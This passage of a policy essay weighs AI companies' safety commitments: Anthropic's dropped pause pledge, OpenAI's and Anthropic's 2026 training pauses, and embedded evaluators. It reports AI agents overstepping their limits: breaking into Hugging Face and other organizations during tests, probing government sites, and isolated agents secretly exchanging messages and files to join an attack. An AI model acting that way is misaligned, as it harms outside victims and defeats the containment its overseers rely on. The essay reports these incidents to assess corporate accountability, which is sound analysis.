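- *A stated substitution rate.* The company says how much later rivals would reach the same capabilities without it, and what this estimate is based on.
- *Exit conditions fixed in advance.* It says what would make it stop, before stopping becomes expensive.
- *Costly acts.* It gives up money or its lead for safety when a company interested only in profit would not.
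- *Power to stop a release.* The people responsible for safety can block a model, and managers can't easily remove them for doing so.
- *Outside checks.* Independent people can see the evidence and publish it without the company's permission.

Defenders of the case have done least to meet the first test. Carlsmith gives no figure in his essay. An honest estimate would be very uncertain, but even a range such as "two to eight months" would let critics look for evidence against it.

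The best-received comment on exit conditions under Carlsmith's essay came from Michael Dickens, who wanted to know under what circumstances Anthropic should leave the race. In reply, Michaël Trazzi raised the possibility that investors would remove Dario Amodei if he tried to pull the company out. Trazzi understood that the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the company's five board seats in November 2024, so investors could not dismiss Amodei on their own. But he thought a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first. If he was right, Anthropic could drop out, but its ability to do so depended on how much money its shareholders were willing to lose.

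### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more capable, used to include an exit condition, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

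Supporters can say that this follows from the "better us than them" case. If a careless rival is only weeks behind, a careful company that stops drops out of the race and barely delays the danger, whereas a company with a longer lead can delay it by the length of that lead. Anthropic also changed the rule openly. It is better for a company to say that it no longer believes in a promise than to leave the promise in place and break it in a crisis.

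A sceptic will reply that the point of fixing a condition in advance is to make the company stop even when stopping harms it. Under the new rule, Anthropic is most likely to pause when it is well ahead, which is when a pause harms it least. Other companies could adopt the same rule, and if they were all close together, none would have to stop. Somebody must also decide what counts as a significant lead, and the company has a stake in that decision.

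Dropping the pledge fits both readings, since a company with a sound case might have done it and a company that was rationalizing would have been at least as likely to. The decision still counts against relying on Anthropic's promises. Keeping the pledge while rivals were catching up would have been much stronger evidence of good faith.

Carlsmith had anticipated this problem in a footnote written about four months earlier. He noted complaints that Anthropic had already weakened the policy, for example by relaxing a security requirement so that it no longer covered employees with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. He had not studied the changes and thought they might be reasonable, but he concluded that they showed the limits of voluntary policies, especially as competition intensifies.

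Carlsmith also discussed an older case. Some early investors had the impression that Anthropic was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, but it later pushed the frontier anyway. He thinks the company's reluctance was genuine, because it had taken costly steps to hold back, and he distinguishes giving up a genuine reluctance from breaking a promise. This distinction matters for judging whether Anthropic was honest, but it matters less for predicting what the company will do, because its restraint did not last either way.

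### Pauses after accidents

Companies did stop some work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

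OpenAI went further in September, after more incidents in which its agents got past restrictions or probed American government websites. According to the Press Trust of India, it paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

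These acts required sacrifices, and they disprove the cynical view that an AI company will never stop for any reason. Someone inside OpenAI evidently had the power to hold back a release. Employees who say a company can act on bad news can now cite an example.

But a company that cared only about profit might have done much the same. A company whose software breaks into another business faces lawsuits, investigations and frightened customers, and a model that exceeds its limits is hard to sell. The companies also paused after accidents, rather than under conditions they had set in advance. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its largest training run, although it had rated the model's hacking ability as critical. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. The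 release was consistent with his essay, which had proposed a joint slowdown.

The cancelled release is better evidence of restraint than the two-week pause, because it probably cost more and came before the public had seen the model do any harm. But if OpenAI will also shelve a dangerous model, it is a less careless rival than the "better us than them" case requires, and Anthropic does less good by competing with it. Amodei could answer that OpenAI behaved better because Anthropic had set an example. That is possible, but OpenAI's own accidents explain its behaviour at least as well.

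The pauses could in principle also test the replacement claim. Google and Anthropic kept announcing models while OpenAI held back, as people who make the claim would expect. But both companies had presumably planned those models long before, so a few weeks is too short to tell whether OpenAI's absence made anyone speed up or slow down.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Of everything the companies have offered, this comes closest to a test that does not depend on motive, because executives, whether selfish or sincere, would face the consequences of what the evaluators published.

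In August the research organization METR published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This was embarrassing for OpenAI, so its publication is some evidence that outsiders can report bad news. But the victim had already made the attack public. Reporting a danger that nobody outside the company knew about would be a harder test.

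On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed an agreement at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Supporters can see it as a first step towards rules that bind every American company, which would weaken each company's excuse for racing the others. Sceptics can point out that it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could abandon it as Anthropic abandoned its pledge.

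In early October the promise of embedded evaluators was less than a month old, too recent to count for much either way. Its value will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they see a model before its release, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. If they can also delay a release, the promise will meet two of the five tests. If the company can edit their reports or end their contracts, they will be much like the chemists at Liggett, where company lawyers collected the notes after every meeting.
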